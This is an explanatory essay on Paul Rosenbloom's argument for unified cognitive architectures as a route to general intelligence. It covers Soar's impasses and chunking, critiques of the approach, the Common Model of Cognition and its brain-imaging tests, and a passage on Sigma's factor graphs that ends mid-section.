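# Paul Rosenbloom's case for unified theories of cognition as a route to general intelligence

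## Newell's programme and the Soar architecture

A unified theory of cognition is an attempt to explain everything a mind does, from recognising a word to planning a journey, with a single set of mechanisms. The name comes from Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, who died in 1992. Researchers in this tradition usually implement the mechanisms as a computer program and test how much thinking it can do. Paul Rosenbloom, one of Newell's doctoral students, has done this for nearly half a century, and holds that it is a way to build general intelligence in machines as well as to explain human intelligence.

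Rosenbloom finished a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 1983 and then taught computer science and psychology at Stanford. He moved to the University of Southern California in 1987 and has been professor emeritus there since 2022. With Newell and a fellow student, John Laird, he built Soar, one of the longest-lived programs of this sort. He later built Sigma, a successor in spirit. In his memoir *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) describes his whole career as the exploration of architectures.

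A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that yield a mind once knowledge and skills are in place. The term comes from computing, where a machine's architecture stays the same while its programs change. Everything added to the architecture that can change, including knowledge, skills and learned parameter values, is called variable content, and the two together make a system. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, illustrates the distinction with Newton's law of gravitation, where the equation is the architecture and the masses and distance are variable content. The equation alone implies that larger masses attract more strongly, but calculating the force requires specific values. Similarly, a cognitive architecture without variable content produces little or no substantial behaviour. Nearly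 every test of an architecture is therefore a test of a whole system, and further argument is needed to establish how much the architecture contributed to the result.

### Why small theories do not add up

Newell's case for unified theories began as a criticism of experimental psychology. The organiser of a symposium on visual information processing had assigned him to comment on all the papers. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, which most bibliographies date to 1973, Newell (1972) praised the experiments but doubted that such work would ever amount to a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, among them the moon illusion and the recency effect in free recall, and 24 either-or questions with which they tried to explain them, such as serial or parallel processing, one memory store or two, and nature or nurture. The title compares these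 to the yes-or-no questions in the parlour game.

But the questions were never settled. While Newell was preparing the talk, a new article offered another explanation of why people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then those from the other than to report them in pairs. The original explanation was 18 years old and some hundreds of papers had followed it, but the new one would not settle the matter either. Newell asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of this work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty oppositions, and said he could not convince himself that it would add up.

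Newell's diagnosis starts from the fact that people can program their own behaviour. Someone multiplying two numbers in their head may use any of several methods, and may switch when the payoff or the wording changes. An experimenter who does not know the method cannot interpret the response times, and one who averages over several methods gets "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". A theory of memory stores and elementary operations does not help if it leaves out the control structure, which determines which operation comes next. Newell compared this to knowing that the programming language Fortran can add and take logarithms but not how its statements follow one another, which is too little to work out which programs are possible. He thought Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 model of memory had this gap, because it fitted a number of tasks precisely but used a control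 process devised separately for each.

Newell suggested that psychologists write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, explain all of one complex task, such as chess, or build a single program that takes in the instructions for the whole collection of small laboratory tasks and performs them. Soar is closest to the last of these. Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, preferred to keep building separate programs.

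Newell made the positive argument later, in the William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987, which became the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990, with Soar as the candidate theory. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) gives a compact version. A person who reads a question and presses a key has perceived, encoded, retrieved, decided and moved in a second or two. Nearly every complete performance uses most of the functions that psychologists study separately. A theory of retrieval alone therefore depends on assumptions about the other functions, and those assumptions can differ from one theory to the next. Because one mind performs all these functions, a single architecture must perform them too.

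That still leaves the question of which architecture. Any design that can run programs can in principle compute whatever is computable, so flexibility by itself hardly narrows the field. The 1989 chapter therefore lists ten requirements. A mind has to

- behave flexibly
- pursue goals rationally
- work in real time
- cope with a rich and changing environment
- use symbols and abstractions
- use language
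- learn
- acquire abilities through development
- live autonomously in a social community
- have some sense of self

The book adds that neurons must be able to implement the architecture, an embryo to grow it and evolution to produce it.

Many candidate architectures could meet any one of the requirements, but Newell bet that few would meet them all. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, for example, stores everything in memory on a tape and reaches it one cell at a time. This is as flexible as a memory can be, but finding an item takes longer as the tape fills up, which is a drawback for a mind that must act in real time. An ordinary computer avoids the delay by jumping straight to an address, but a programmer has to work out the addressing scheme in advance, and a mind that learns by itself has no programmer. Newell and colleagues suggest that the need to act in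 real time and the need to learn unaided together favour a recognition memory like Soar's, in which the present situation calls up whatever is relevant to it.

The book also sorts human action into four bands by how long it takes. The biological band covers neural events lasting up to about 10 milliseconds. The cognitive band runs from about 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds and includes single retrievals, simple choices and short routines. The rational band covers minutes to hours, and the social band covers days to months. The bands matter for testing because behaviour over an hour depends mostly on people's goals and knowledge, so very different architectures could lead to the same prediction. Knowledge has little time to affect behaviour within a few hundred milliseconds, so timing at that scale reveals more of the fixed machinery. Soar's proponents accordingly assign around 10 milliseconds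 to a single access to its long-term memory and around 100 milliseconds to a decision.

### How early Soar worked

In the mid-1980s, Soar had a single long-term memory that held only rules. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes the design in detail. Each rule paired conditions with actions, and Soar checked the conditions against working memory, a temporary store that described the current goals and situation. A rule was more like a memory than a step to carry out. Its conditions determined when it was relevant, and its actions held the content that went into working memory when the rule fired. All matching rules fired in parallel, whereas most rule-based programs of the time treated rules as steps and had to select one matching rule to run.

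Soar treats every task as search in a problem space, which is a set of possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. In chess, the states are positions and the operators are legal moves. In one of Soar's larger applications, configuring computers to order, the states were partly configured machines and the main operators added components. For each goal, Soar selects a problem space, a state and an operator, making each choice in a two-phase cycle.

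During the elaboration phase, matching rules fire and their additions let further rules fire, until nothing new matches. Some of the additions are preferences, which are data structures that mark a candidate as acceptable or rejected, as better or worse than another candidate, or as best or worst. A fixed decision procedure then uses these preferences to choose a candidate. If one candidate dominates the others, the procedure selects it, and if several dominate equally, it picks one of them at random.

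Often the preferences do not settle the choice. Soar has then reached an impasse, the point at which it lacks the knowledge to decide what to do next. There were four kinds:

- a tie, where several candidates are acceptable and nothing ranks them
- a conflict, where the preferences make each of two candidates better than the other
- a rejection, where the preferences exclude every candidate
- a no-change, where the elaboration phase ends without suggesting anything, often because no rule can carry out the selected operator

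Soar creates a subgoal to resolve every impasse, and all its subgoals arise this way. Each subgoal has its own problem space, state and operators, so Soar's full machinery is available within it. Another impasse there leads to a further subgoal. Laird called this universal subgoaling.

### A choice between two moves

The Soar manual uses a toy task with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom, and each operator moves one block. For simplicity, suppose the rules propose only two opening moves, A onto B and B onto C.

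Both moves are acceptable and no rule ranks them, so the decision procedure finds a tie and Soar creates a subgoal. In the subgoal, look-ahead rules try each move on an internal copy of the situation, without moving the real blocks. According to the Soar tutorial, this is done internally because actions outside the program may be impossible to undo. Moving B onto C first leaves one more move to complete the tower, for a total of two. Moving A onto B first takes four moves in total, because A must come off before B can go onto C, and then A must go back onto B. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for moving B onto C over moving A onto B. Once this preference is in working memory, the decision procedure can choose, which ends the impasse and removes the subgoal and its copy of the blocks.

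Chunking is the learning that turns this episode into a new rule. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes how it works in a later version of the program that keeps the same core idea. Soar starts from the result, here the new preference, and looks at the rule that created it and at what that rule tested. Anything tested that already existed outside the subgoal becomes a condition of the new rule. For anything that arose only inside the subgoal, Soar goes back to the rule that made it and looks at what *that* rule tested, and so on until only outside facts remain. Variables take the place of the internal labels for particular objects. In English, the new rule would come out roughly as follows:

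> If the goal is to have x on y and y on z, all three blocks are clear and on the table, and the moves x onto y and y onto z are both available, then prefer y onto z.

The next time this situation comes up, the rule fires in the elaboration phase and supplies the preference before the decision, so no tie occurs. The rule also covers blocks that Soar has never moved. Its conditions do not include the blocks' colours, because the look-ahead did not test them. If a look-ahead rule had unnecessarily tested colour, the new rule would apply only to blocks of the same colours. How widely a chunk applies thus depends on the problem solving that produced it.

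Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied chunks, or learned rules, that take so long to match against working memory that a program can run more slowly after learning them, even though it takes fewer steps. In the worst case matching is NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the matching time from growing very rapidly as the problem gets larger.

Psychologists had a different worry, that psychological theory in Soar was undetermined. In the blocks example, the tie and the subgoal come from the architecture, but the look-ahead rules are variable content, and a modeller could have written others, such as a rule to pick at random. If a person's moves match the model, it isn't clear how much the match supports Soar. Commentators on Newell's book included this problem in a long list of weaknesses, which Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird (1993) reprinted in *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory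 of Cognition* as a set of challenges to meet. The list also included emotion, consciousness, the handling of uncertainty and Soar's bias towards artificial intelligence. The complaint about undetermined theory concerns a central aim of Newell's programme, because he had looked to an architecture for the discipline that the separate small models lacked.

### Where chunking came from

Chunking is older than Soar. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller used the word "chunk" for a pattern that memory holds as a single item, which explained why the span of short-term memory stays about the same whether the items are simple or complex. Newell and Rosenbloom made it the basis of a theory of practice. By Rosenbloom's account, he had come back to Carnegie Mellon in 1979 with an architecture of his own and little idea of where to take it, when Newell asked for help with a regularity in how people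 speed up at a task. Their 1981 chapter on it describes the speed-up with a power law:

T = BN^(−α)

Here T is the time a person needs on trial number N, B is the time on the first trial, and α sets how fast the time falls. For example, if B is 10 seconds and α is 0.4, the formula gives 10 seconds on trial 1, 4.0 seconds on trial 10 and 1.6 seconds on trial 100. Every tenfold increase in practice multiplies the time by about 0.4, so the time falls by 6 seconds over the first nine repetitions but by only 2.4 seconds over the next ninety. The full version that Newell and Rosenbloom fitted to data, T = A + B(N + E)^(−α), adds a minimum time A and an allowance E for practice before the experiment began.

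Chunking offered an explanation for this shape. Small patterns in a task recur constantly, so a chunk for one of them is useful almost at once. Large patterns are rarer, so once a person has learned the small ones, each further gain takes longer to arrive. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, implemented a limited version of the theory in a program and ran it on a reaction-time task with 1,023 alternatives. The program's practice curves, measured in program cycles, followed a power law.

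Rosenbloom recalls that compressing a run of rule firings into one rule was easier than getting a program to learn the right rules at the right times without task-specific guidance. The second problem held him up for at least a year, during which he put much of his energy into a program that played Othello at championship level. The solution was to tie learning to impasses. An impasse marks a gap in the program's knowledge, so the work that fills the gap is worth saving. Laird and Newell had meanwhile been building Soar, a general problem solver also based on rules and impasses, and the three of them combined it with Rosenbloom's learning method.

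The power law itself has not held up well. Evans, Brown and colleagues recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* how researchers traced it to averaging over participants. An exponential curve, on which each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, describes individual people better. But fast learners soon stop improving while slow ones continue, so the average of their curves has a long, shallow tail that resembles a power law even if nobody in the group follows one. Exponentials, like power laws, also require improvement to be steepest at the start, and some people plainly begin slowly. A delayed exponential allows for a slow start, and the evidence favoured it in a clear majority of the paper's experimental paradigms. Other researchers disputed the explanation. People sometimes change strategy partway through practice, such as from working out an answer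 to remembering it, and a single smooth curve then covers two different processes. Newell's own 1972 warning about averaging over methods applies here.

Chunking can still be a good way for a program to learn, whatever the shape of human practice curves, but the case for it as a model of human learning is weaker than it was in 1981. Newell and Rosenbloom set out to find a learning mechanism that would inevitably produce power laws. If individual learners do not follow power laws, that counts against the mechanism as a model of how they learn.

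## Why Rosenbloom wants the whole mind built together

Newell aimed his criticism mainly at psychologists. Rosenbloom extends it to artificial intelligence. The field set out to build complete artificial minds but, as he tells it, spent most of its history on individual parts. He says that most colleagues regard people who devote themselves to the whole mind as "eccentric at best".

He summarised his reasons in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published as *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*. Together with his later writing, it yields three claims:

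- Improving abilities one at a time leads to local optima, designs that are good at one job but cannot grow into a general intelligence.
- Some results appear only when abilities interact within one system.
- Human minds show that at least one integrated design works, so AI and cognitive science can share their findings.

Rosenbloom also said in the interview that, when teaching, he loosely defines intelligence as the shared abilities that make a system "general, literate, rational, autonomous and collaborative". He looks to a cognitive architecture to support these abilities. By this definition, a collection of excellent separate programs is not intelligent unless something common underlies them. The definition describes what Rosenbloom is looking for, but it isn't evidence that one architecture is the way to get it.

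### Local optima

Rosenbloom is willing to accept weaker performance on individual abilities in exchange for a better whole. Tuning an ability in isolation can lead to a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. For example, a team that tunes a speech recogniser on isolated recordings may settle on a design that can't use what a listener knows about the conversation.

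This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can compare AI's actual history with the alternative. Integrated designs can get stuck as well. Rosenbloom describes a line of architectures, such as the successive versions of Soar, as a search within one fairly compact region of all the possible architectures. By the late 1990s he could find no way to take Soar further while keeping it simple. Building the whole mind from the start changes which revisions count as improvements, but the search can still end at a design that no small revision improves, even when a very different design would be better.

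Herbert Simon preferred what he called models of middle range. He agreed with Newell that a separate small theory for each phenomenon explained too little, but he thought a program could cover a family of tasks without covering the whole mind. One such program was the General Problem Solver, which he built with Newell and Cliff Shaw. It worked on the same kinds of problem that experimenters gave to people, so researchers could compare its steps with a person's. A good reason to work at this scale is that relatively few parts can be at fault when a model of problem solving fails, whereas an error in a model of the whole mind could be almost anywhere. Researchers can also join the smaller models later, once they have shown that each one works. In *Allen Newell*, his memoir of Newell for the National Academy of Sciences, Simon still credited the work that led to Soar with "vast progress" towards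 a general theory.

AI's record also supports working on narrow problems. *Thinking About Thinking* (Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, 2022) lists programs that translate languages, drive cars, play board games at world-champion level and work out the structure of proteins, each designed for a single task. Work of this kind has a clear measure of success. Rosenbloom told Muehlhauser that such measures make progress easy to see and the work easier to defend as science, although what they measure may not be quite what the researchers set out to achieve.

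Integrated architectures have had applications too. In the late 1990s, copies of Soar flew simulated aircraft in large military demonstrations, with each copy acting as one pilot, and some key observers had the impression that people were at the controls. But integrated architectures have had far fewer applications than narrow AI, and Rosenbloom acknowledges that large language models have begun to blur the distinction between the two.

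If local optima are a real danger, someone must eventually judge each part by what it does for the whole. Whether this has to happen first depends on how hard it is to change a part later. If every ability relies on a way of representing knowledge that suited only the first one, late integration means starting again. But researchers who can adapt the parts can develop them separately first and integrate them later.

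Sigma's origins fit the second possibility better. Its core comes from graphical models, a technique for reasoning with probabilities that other researchers developed while largely considering cognitive architectures irrelevant. Rosenbloom writes that architecture researchers were slow to absorb the deeper insights of this work, and that attempts like Sigma could appear only after others had merged it with older symbolic methods. The danger of local optima is therefore a reason to integrate at some point, but to show that integration must come first, Rosenbloom would need evidence that separately developed parts usually can't be made to fit.

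### Results that depend on interaction

The claim about interactions has better evidence. Part of Rosenbloom's doctoral thesis concerned stimulus-response compatibility. For example, people respond faster and make fewer errors when the upper of two buttons calls a lift to go up than when the lower one does. Psychologists had studied this effect for more than two decades without a general theory of it. Rosenbloom noticed that he could predict the differences in response time by counting the steps in simple programs for the tasks. He then added this account to the architecture in which he had already implemented chunking. The combined system could model the effect, the speed-up from practice, and how the two interact when people repeat a task. Modelling the interaction took no additional work, whereas two separate theories would have needed a third to connect them.

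Data chunking is a more surprising case, because Newell and Rosenbloom had devised chunking to explain how practice makes people faster, and it was not obvious that Soar could also use it to learn facts from outside. Suppose Soar sees a dog with the name "Rex" on a label and must recall the name later. If Soar simply copies the name from the label, chunking traces the result back to the label and makes the label a condition of the new rule. The rule then supplies the name only while the label is in view, when Soar doesn't need the rule.

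The solution was for Soar to construct the name instead of copying it. In a subgoal, Soar assembles the name from letters already in its memory and uses the label only to decide which letter to choose next. When early Soar traced the origin of a result, it ignored knowledge that only guided the search, on the assumption that such knowledge affects how quickly Soar finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. The label is therefore not a condition of the new rule, which produces "Rex" when Soar sees the dog and has the goal of naming it. Soar has learned something that did not follow from its existing knowledge, without its designers adding a mechanism. Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell demonstrated this kind of learning in 1987. Someone studying only practice would have had little reason to look for it.

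However, data chunking did not last as Soar's account of memory. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird acknowledged "significant questions" about how Soar handled facts and past episodes, and attributed them mainly to the requirement that all learning go through chunking. Laird later gave Soar separate memories for facts, with their own ways of learning. Rosenbloom said the problem was that Soar had to interrupt its other activities to memorise something, when the two needed to happen in parallel.

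In a sense this failure also supports Rosenbloom's claim, because the problem would never have appeared in a program that only memorised facts. But neither example required a whole mind. The lift buttons involved two phenomena, and data chunking involved search, learning and memory. Simon could have accepted both as good reasons to build somewhat larger models.

### The human example

Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird describe humans as the only system proven capable of general intelligence. In his memoir, Rosenbloom says he has long believed that at least one path to a unified AI follows the blueprint of the human mind at some level of abstraction. If so, AI and psychology can borrow from each other. His own best example is chunking, which began as a theory of how people improve with practice. It remained useful to AI even after the evidence for the power law of practice weakened, which suggests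 that a psychological theory can give engineers good ideas even if it is wrong.

The human mind proves that an integrated mind is possible, but that is not enough to justify a research strategy. It does not show that an integrated mind is the only kind of general intelligence or the easiest to build, and Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird accept that a fundamentally different approach could conceivably succeed. It also leaves open whether researchers should start with a plan for the whole mind, since evolution produced integrated human minds without one.

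Working in both fields also left Rosenbloom somewhat outside each. At Stanford he held a joint post in computer science and psychology, but by his third-year renewal the psychologists clearly did not want him to stay in their department. He thinks this may have been because he ran no experiments on people and had only an abstract connection to modelling human thought.

### Can the data count against an architecture?

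Findings about human minds are most useful to AI if they are correct, but critics doubted that Soar's successes had established much about people. Commentators on Newell's book had already complained that Soar left psychological theory undetermined, because a modeller could match almost any behaviour by choosing what knowledge to give the system.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice argued in *Soar and the Case for Unified Theories of Cognition* (1995) that Newell had not overcome the difficulties of the grand theories of the 1930s, when psychologists such as Clark Hull tried to explain all learning with one set of principles. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program will not run until its author has settled many details that the theory does not specify, so a match with human data may be due to those details. They concluded that Soar was an impressive body of research,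 but that its methods were insecure, its theory was ill specified and it did not stand up to close empirical testing. They did not rule out unified theories altogether.

Defenders can reply that an architecture still constrains its models. Rosenbloom points out that even an architecture that can compute anything computable limits the kinds of skills and knowledge a system can use *directly*. He also compares architectures to the research programmes described by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which scientists protect a hard core of theory and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. Lakatos considered these adjustments respectable if they led to successful new predictions, and a sign of decline if they only explained away failures. By this standard, a long run of successful predictions from the same fixed mechanisms would be strong evidence for Soar, far stronger than a single good fit.

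That reply depends on knowing which mechanisms are fixed, but Rosenbloom concedes that the boundary between a cognitive architecture and the details of its implementation is fuzzy. Researchers usually have no specification of Soar or of ACT-R, the other leading architecture, beyond the running code, informal descriptions and the developers' own ideas. Several attempts to specify Soar formally had at most a passing effect. Researchers can't tell which failures count against a theory if they don't know which parts of the code belong to it. Cooper and Shallice therefore seem to have been largely right that the theory was ill specified.

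Another way to reduce the modeller's freedom is to have the program learn more of its knowledge itself. Rosie, an AI based on Soar that Laird helped to develop, learns 60 puzzles and games from instructions in English and can apply what it learns in one game to another. Its developers still have to build in the ability to follow instructions, but they have less opportunity to tailor its knowledge to each game.

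An engineer might not care that an architecture could produce other behaviour too, as long as it makes intelligent behaviour easier to produce. But the engineer then needs some other measure of success. Researchers have held several workshops and written papers on how to evaluate cognitive architectures rigorously, but Rosenbloom judges that none of these efforts has "truly succeeded".

Rosenbloom describes himself as more an explorer than an experimenter. He asks whether an architecture works as hoped, how wide a range of behaviour it covers, how simple and elegant it is, and how much insight it gives. Controlled experiments mostly refine the answer to the first question. He says they have at times seemed almost like afterthoughts, done for publication, though he calls this an exaggeration. He expects exploration to give way to rigorous theory and experiment as a discipline matures. But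 Soar is more than four decades old, and his four questions give no agreed way to tell whether it is closer to general intelligence than a rival with a very different design.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Without an agreed test, researchers can at least ask whether people who built different architectures arrived at similar designs. In 2013 Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, closed a symposium with a sketch of what a standard model of the mind might contain. To the surprise of Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who had organised the meeting, participants from several fields agreed with it. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published a fuller version in 2017, covering Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. After a community poll, they renamed it from the Standard Model of the Mind to the Common Model of Cognition, because some colleagues feared the original name would pressure everyone to conform.

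The model has five parts. A short-term working memory sits at the centre, connected to a long-term memory for skills, a long-term memory for facts, a perception module and an action module. All communication between the parts passes through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and action. Sixteen assumptions go with this layout. According to several of them:

- processing runs in parallel, both within each module and across modules
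- sequential behaviour arises from a cycle that selects actions, at about 50 milliseconds per cycle in humans
- symbols carry numerical information, such as how active a memory is
- learning happens a little at a time, as a side effect of whatever the system is doing

The agreement between ACT-R and Soar is the most impressive part, because the two started from rather different places. Laird explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that ACT-R's main goal was to model human behaviour, while Soar's was to build general AI agents. Sigma fits less well because it is less complete and departs from the consensus on what belongs to the architecture and what should emerge once knowledge and skills are added. Researchers have since mapped more than a dozen architectures onto the model or described them in its terms, although one survey counted 84 architectures, 49 of them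 under active development.

This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom all earned doctorates in computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Newell supervised Laird and Rosenbloom, while John Anderson, the creator of ACT-R, supervised Lebiere and sat on Rosenbloom's dissertation committee. Sigma is in many ways a descendant of Soar. Rosenbloom concedes that the three architectures belong to one broad Carnegie Mellon tradition and that a consensus among them should not be very surprising. He hopes the wider literature the three researchers considered kept the model from being too parochial, and he accepts that it needed agreement from many more people. The working groups meant to develop it have since become inactive.

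Some researchers also question how deep the agreement goes. Bello and Bringsjord (2017), in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, objected that matching boxes and arrows does not show that the architectures converge. They asked for a proof that the three architectures express a simple fact, such as that any number multiplied by 1 is itself, in logically equivalent ways. This seems too strict, since two theories can agree about how a mind is organised while using different notations. Their objection about working memory is harder to answer. ACT-R holds one item in each of its buffers, whereas Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, so the same box in the diagram stands for quite different things. They also complained that the model leaves out consciousness. Hinrichs and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*, warned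 that settling on a model too early could marginalise promising alternatives.

### Testing the model on brain scans

In a 2021 paper in *NeuroImage*, a team led by Andrea Stocco at the University of Washington tested whether the Common Model describes how activity spreads between regions of the human brain. They used functional MRI scans from 200 people performing seven tasks, according to *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021). The team assigned each of the model's five parts to a brain region, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex and memory for skills to the basal ganglia.

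The method, dynamic causal modelling, represents the changing activity of the regions with an equation:

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions and x describes outside events, such as the appearance of a picture. A contains the strength of each connection between regions, and C contains the effect of the events on each region. Removing a connection sets its entry in A to zero, so the proposed architectures differ in which entries can be nonzero. For each architecture, a program finds the strengths that best reproduce a person's scans, and the researchers then compare the fits.

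Rosenbloom reports that the Common Model had an "overwhelming statistical dominance" over six alternatives. Three were hub-and-spoke designs, with the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe as the hub through which every signal passes. The other three were hierarchies that led from perception to action, each with the basal ganglia at a different point.

Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, repeated the comparison on 168 people who were scanned while doing no task. The Common Model again came first, and the evidence favoured it over every rival by a factor of more than 10^250. That factor is the product of the evidence from all participants, and it averages about 31 or more per person. A second analysis, which allowed different architectures to suit different people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people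 than any rival.

These results are strong, but they support a narrower claim than they might suggest. All seven candidates used the same five parts, so the studies compared ways of connecting those parts and did not test whether the mind is divided into them. The Common Model is also very close to one of its rivals. Sibert and colleagues note that it is broadly a hub-and-spoke design centred on working memory, with an added direct connection between perception and action. The six rivals were simplified brain layouts, not competing cognitive architectures.

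Dynamic causal modelling can only rank the candidates that researchers give it. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, therefore used another method to infer a network directly from the task data. The network shared many connections with the Common Model. This adds support for the model, although the data and some of the researchers were the same as before. Stocco also has ties to the tradition he was testing, since he did postdoctoral work with Anderson and later collaborated with the three researchers who proposed the model.

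A good fit to human brains makes the Common Model a more credible blueprint for building a humanlike mind. The fit cannot show that a machine with the same layout would be intelligent, because the fitted equations reproduce patterns of brain activity without solving any of the tasks. It also cannot show that a machine with a different layout would fall short. To test this, researchers would have to build both kinds of machine and compare what they can do.

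## From Soar to Sigma: a few general mechanisms or many special ones

Rosenbloom and Laird agree that one architecture should cover the whole mind, but they came to differ over how many mechanisms it needs. Early Soar had a single long-term memory and a single way of learning, and Rosenbloom was excited by how much behaviour came out of so few parts. By the late 1990s he knew something was missing but not what. He spent a sabbatical trying to model emotion in Soar, then stopped working on the architecture. He told the podcast Brain Inspired that the sabbatical had produced little more than a model of frustration, in which the program kept reflecting at deeper and deeper levels without making progress.

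Laird carried on by dropping a constraint that he and Rosenbloom had followed until then, that Soar should have at most one module for each major ability. Rosenbloom had been unwilling to consider dropping it.

### Why Laird added modules

The main problem was that early Soar had to interrupt other work to memorise a fact. Rosenbloom (2015), in *Supraarchitectural Capability Integration*, traces this to chunking's dependence on impasses. Chunking suits look-ahead search, where a tie between moves has already halted normal work. But a robot that passes a door with a name on it may already have a next step, so it would have to create an artificial impasse to learn the name. Learning facts by chunking therefore never got beyond standalone demonstrations, and Laird added separate memories that could work alongside the rules.

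The version of Soar that Laird described in 2022 has three long-term memories. Procedural memory still holds rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory stores a snapshot of the current situation after every decision. A rule retrieves a fact or an episode by supplying a partial description, and the memory returns the best match. A spatial-visual system handles images and three-dimensional scenes. Soar still learns rules by chunking, and it also uses reinforcement learning to adjust numerical preferences for operators according to the rewards that follow.

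Laird illustrates how the parts work together with a short exercise. Soar is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person named by the new word. Rules interpret the instructions and trigger the rotation in the spatial-visual system, and Soar recognises the result as "MOM". It then retrieves the identity of the mother's sister from semantic memory and its most recent meeting with her from episodic memory.

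With this design, Soar has made decisions within about 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in all three long-term memories, and researchers have used it to control more than 20 real robots. The modules also interact in the way Rosenbloom values. For example, reinforcement learning can tune the initial numbers in rules that chunking creates, and it can use mental imagery's predictions of collisions in a video game. An architecture therefore doesn't need to be limited to a few mechanisms to benefit from such interactions.

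But separate mechanisms do not always work together. Soar doesn't use chunking when numerical preferences decide what happens in a subgoal, because chunking relies on the same reasoning always giving the same result. Semantic memory also has no automatic learning, so a Soar program has to store each fact deliberately.

Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that a humanlike AI should have. He gave it a "yes" for eight, "partial" for five, including language and learning from experience, and "no" for a sense of self and for common-sense knowledge. He added that a harsher judge might reduce many of the "yes" ratings to "partial", since an ability shown on a few tasks may not work on every task. After 40 years with Soar, he felt "essential elements" were still missing.

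### The lessons Rosenbloom took from Soar

Rosenbloom spent about a decade on other work, much of it finding new research directions for his institute, before he began Sigma in 2008. Meanwhile, AI researchers made great progress with probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain knowledge as a network. A paper on one very general kind, the factor graph, gave him what he calls "a true aha moment". *Towards a New Cognitive Hourglass* (Rosenbloom, 2009), one of his first papers on the idea, proposed to keep looking for uniformity, but one level down, in the machinery that implements the architecture.

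He told Muehlhauser that five lessons from Soar had shaped Sigma:

- **An architecture should unify the mind's abilities.** Soar mainly unified thinking. Rosenbloom wanted to include perception, movement and emotion as well, which he calls grand unification.
- **A few general mechanisms can produce many abilities.** Newell urged his colleagues to "listen to the architecture", which meant finding out what the existing mechanisms could do before adding more. Rosenbloom's version of this is functional elegance.
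- **The program has to run fast enough for complex experiments.** This became the aim of sufficient efficiency, with a target of about 50 milliseconds per cycle.
- **Control works well as three nested loops.** A single cycle produces a quick reaction, a series of cycles produces step-by-step deliberation, and an impasse leads to reflection. Each loop is slower and more flexible than the one inside it. Ideally, something like chunking turns the results of the slow loops into knowledge that the fast ones can use.
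- **Early Soar's mechanisms were not general enough.** Laird responded to this by adding modules, and Rosenbloom by looking for more general mechanisms.

Sigma's fourth aim is generic cognition, which means using the same architecture to model human thought and to build humanlike AI.

Functional elegance does not require the smallest possible number of mechanisms. Rosenbloom places Sigma between AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that uses very few mechanisms, and LIDA, an architecture that uses many. Sigma is nearer to AIXI but includes some extra mechanisms to run fast enough.

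### How Sigma works

Sigma has two layers. A modeller writes knowledge in the upper layer, the cognitive architecture, as *conditionals*, which can act as rules, probabilistic links or a mixture of the two. Sigma translates the conditionals into the lower layer, the graphical architecture, where the computation takes place. Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun (2017) base this design on the hypothesis that progress depends on combining what researchers have learned about cognitive architectures and graphical models. They call this the graphical architecture hypothesis in *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System*.

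The lower layer consists of factor graphs. A factor graph splits a function of many variables into a product of smaller functions, called factors, which saves work. Suppose a function of x, y and z is the product of f(x, y) and g(y, z), and Sigma needs its total for each value of y. It can add up each factor separately:

Σₓ Σ_z f(x, y) g(y, z) = [Σₓ f(x, y)] × [Σ_z g(y, z)]

If each variable has 10 possible values, the full function has 1,000 entries, but the two factors have only 100 each. The sum-product algorithm uses this factoring across the whole graph. Each node multiplies the messages it receives, sums out the variables the next node does not need, and passes on the result. Sigma can take the maximum instead of the sum to find the single best answer.

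For example, suppose Sigma has to work out whether an object is a cup or a ball. Before looking, it gives a cup a probability of 0.6 and a ball 0.4. It also has a table in which a cup is red with probability 0.2 and a ball is red with probability 0.7. When Sigma sees that the object is red, the table sends the message 0.2 for cup and 0.7 for ball. The node for the object multiplies these numbers by the prior probabilities:

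- cup: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- ball: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives 0.3 for cup and 0.7 for ball. Messages can also travel the other way, to features Sigma has not observed, which is how it retrieves facts from memory. If 90% of cups and no balls have handles, Sigma now gives a handle a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

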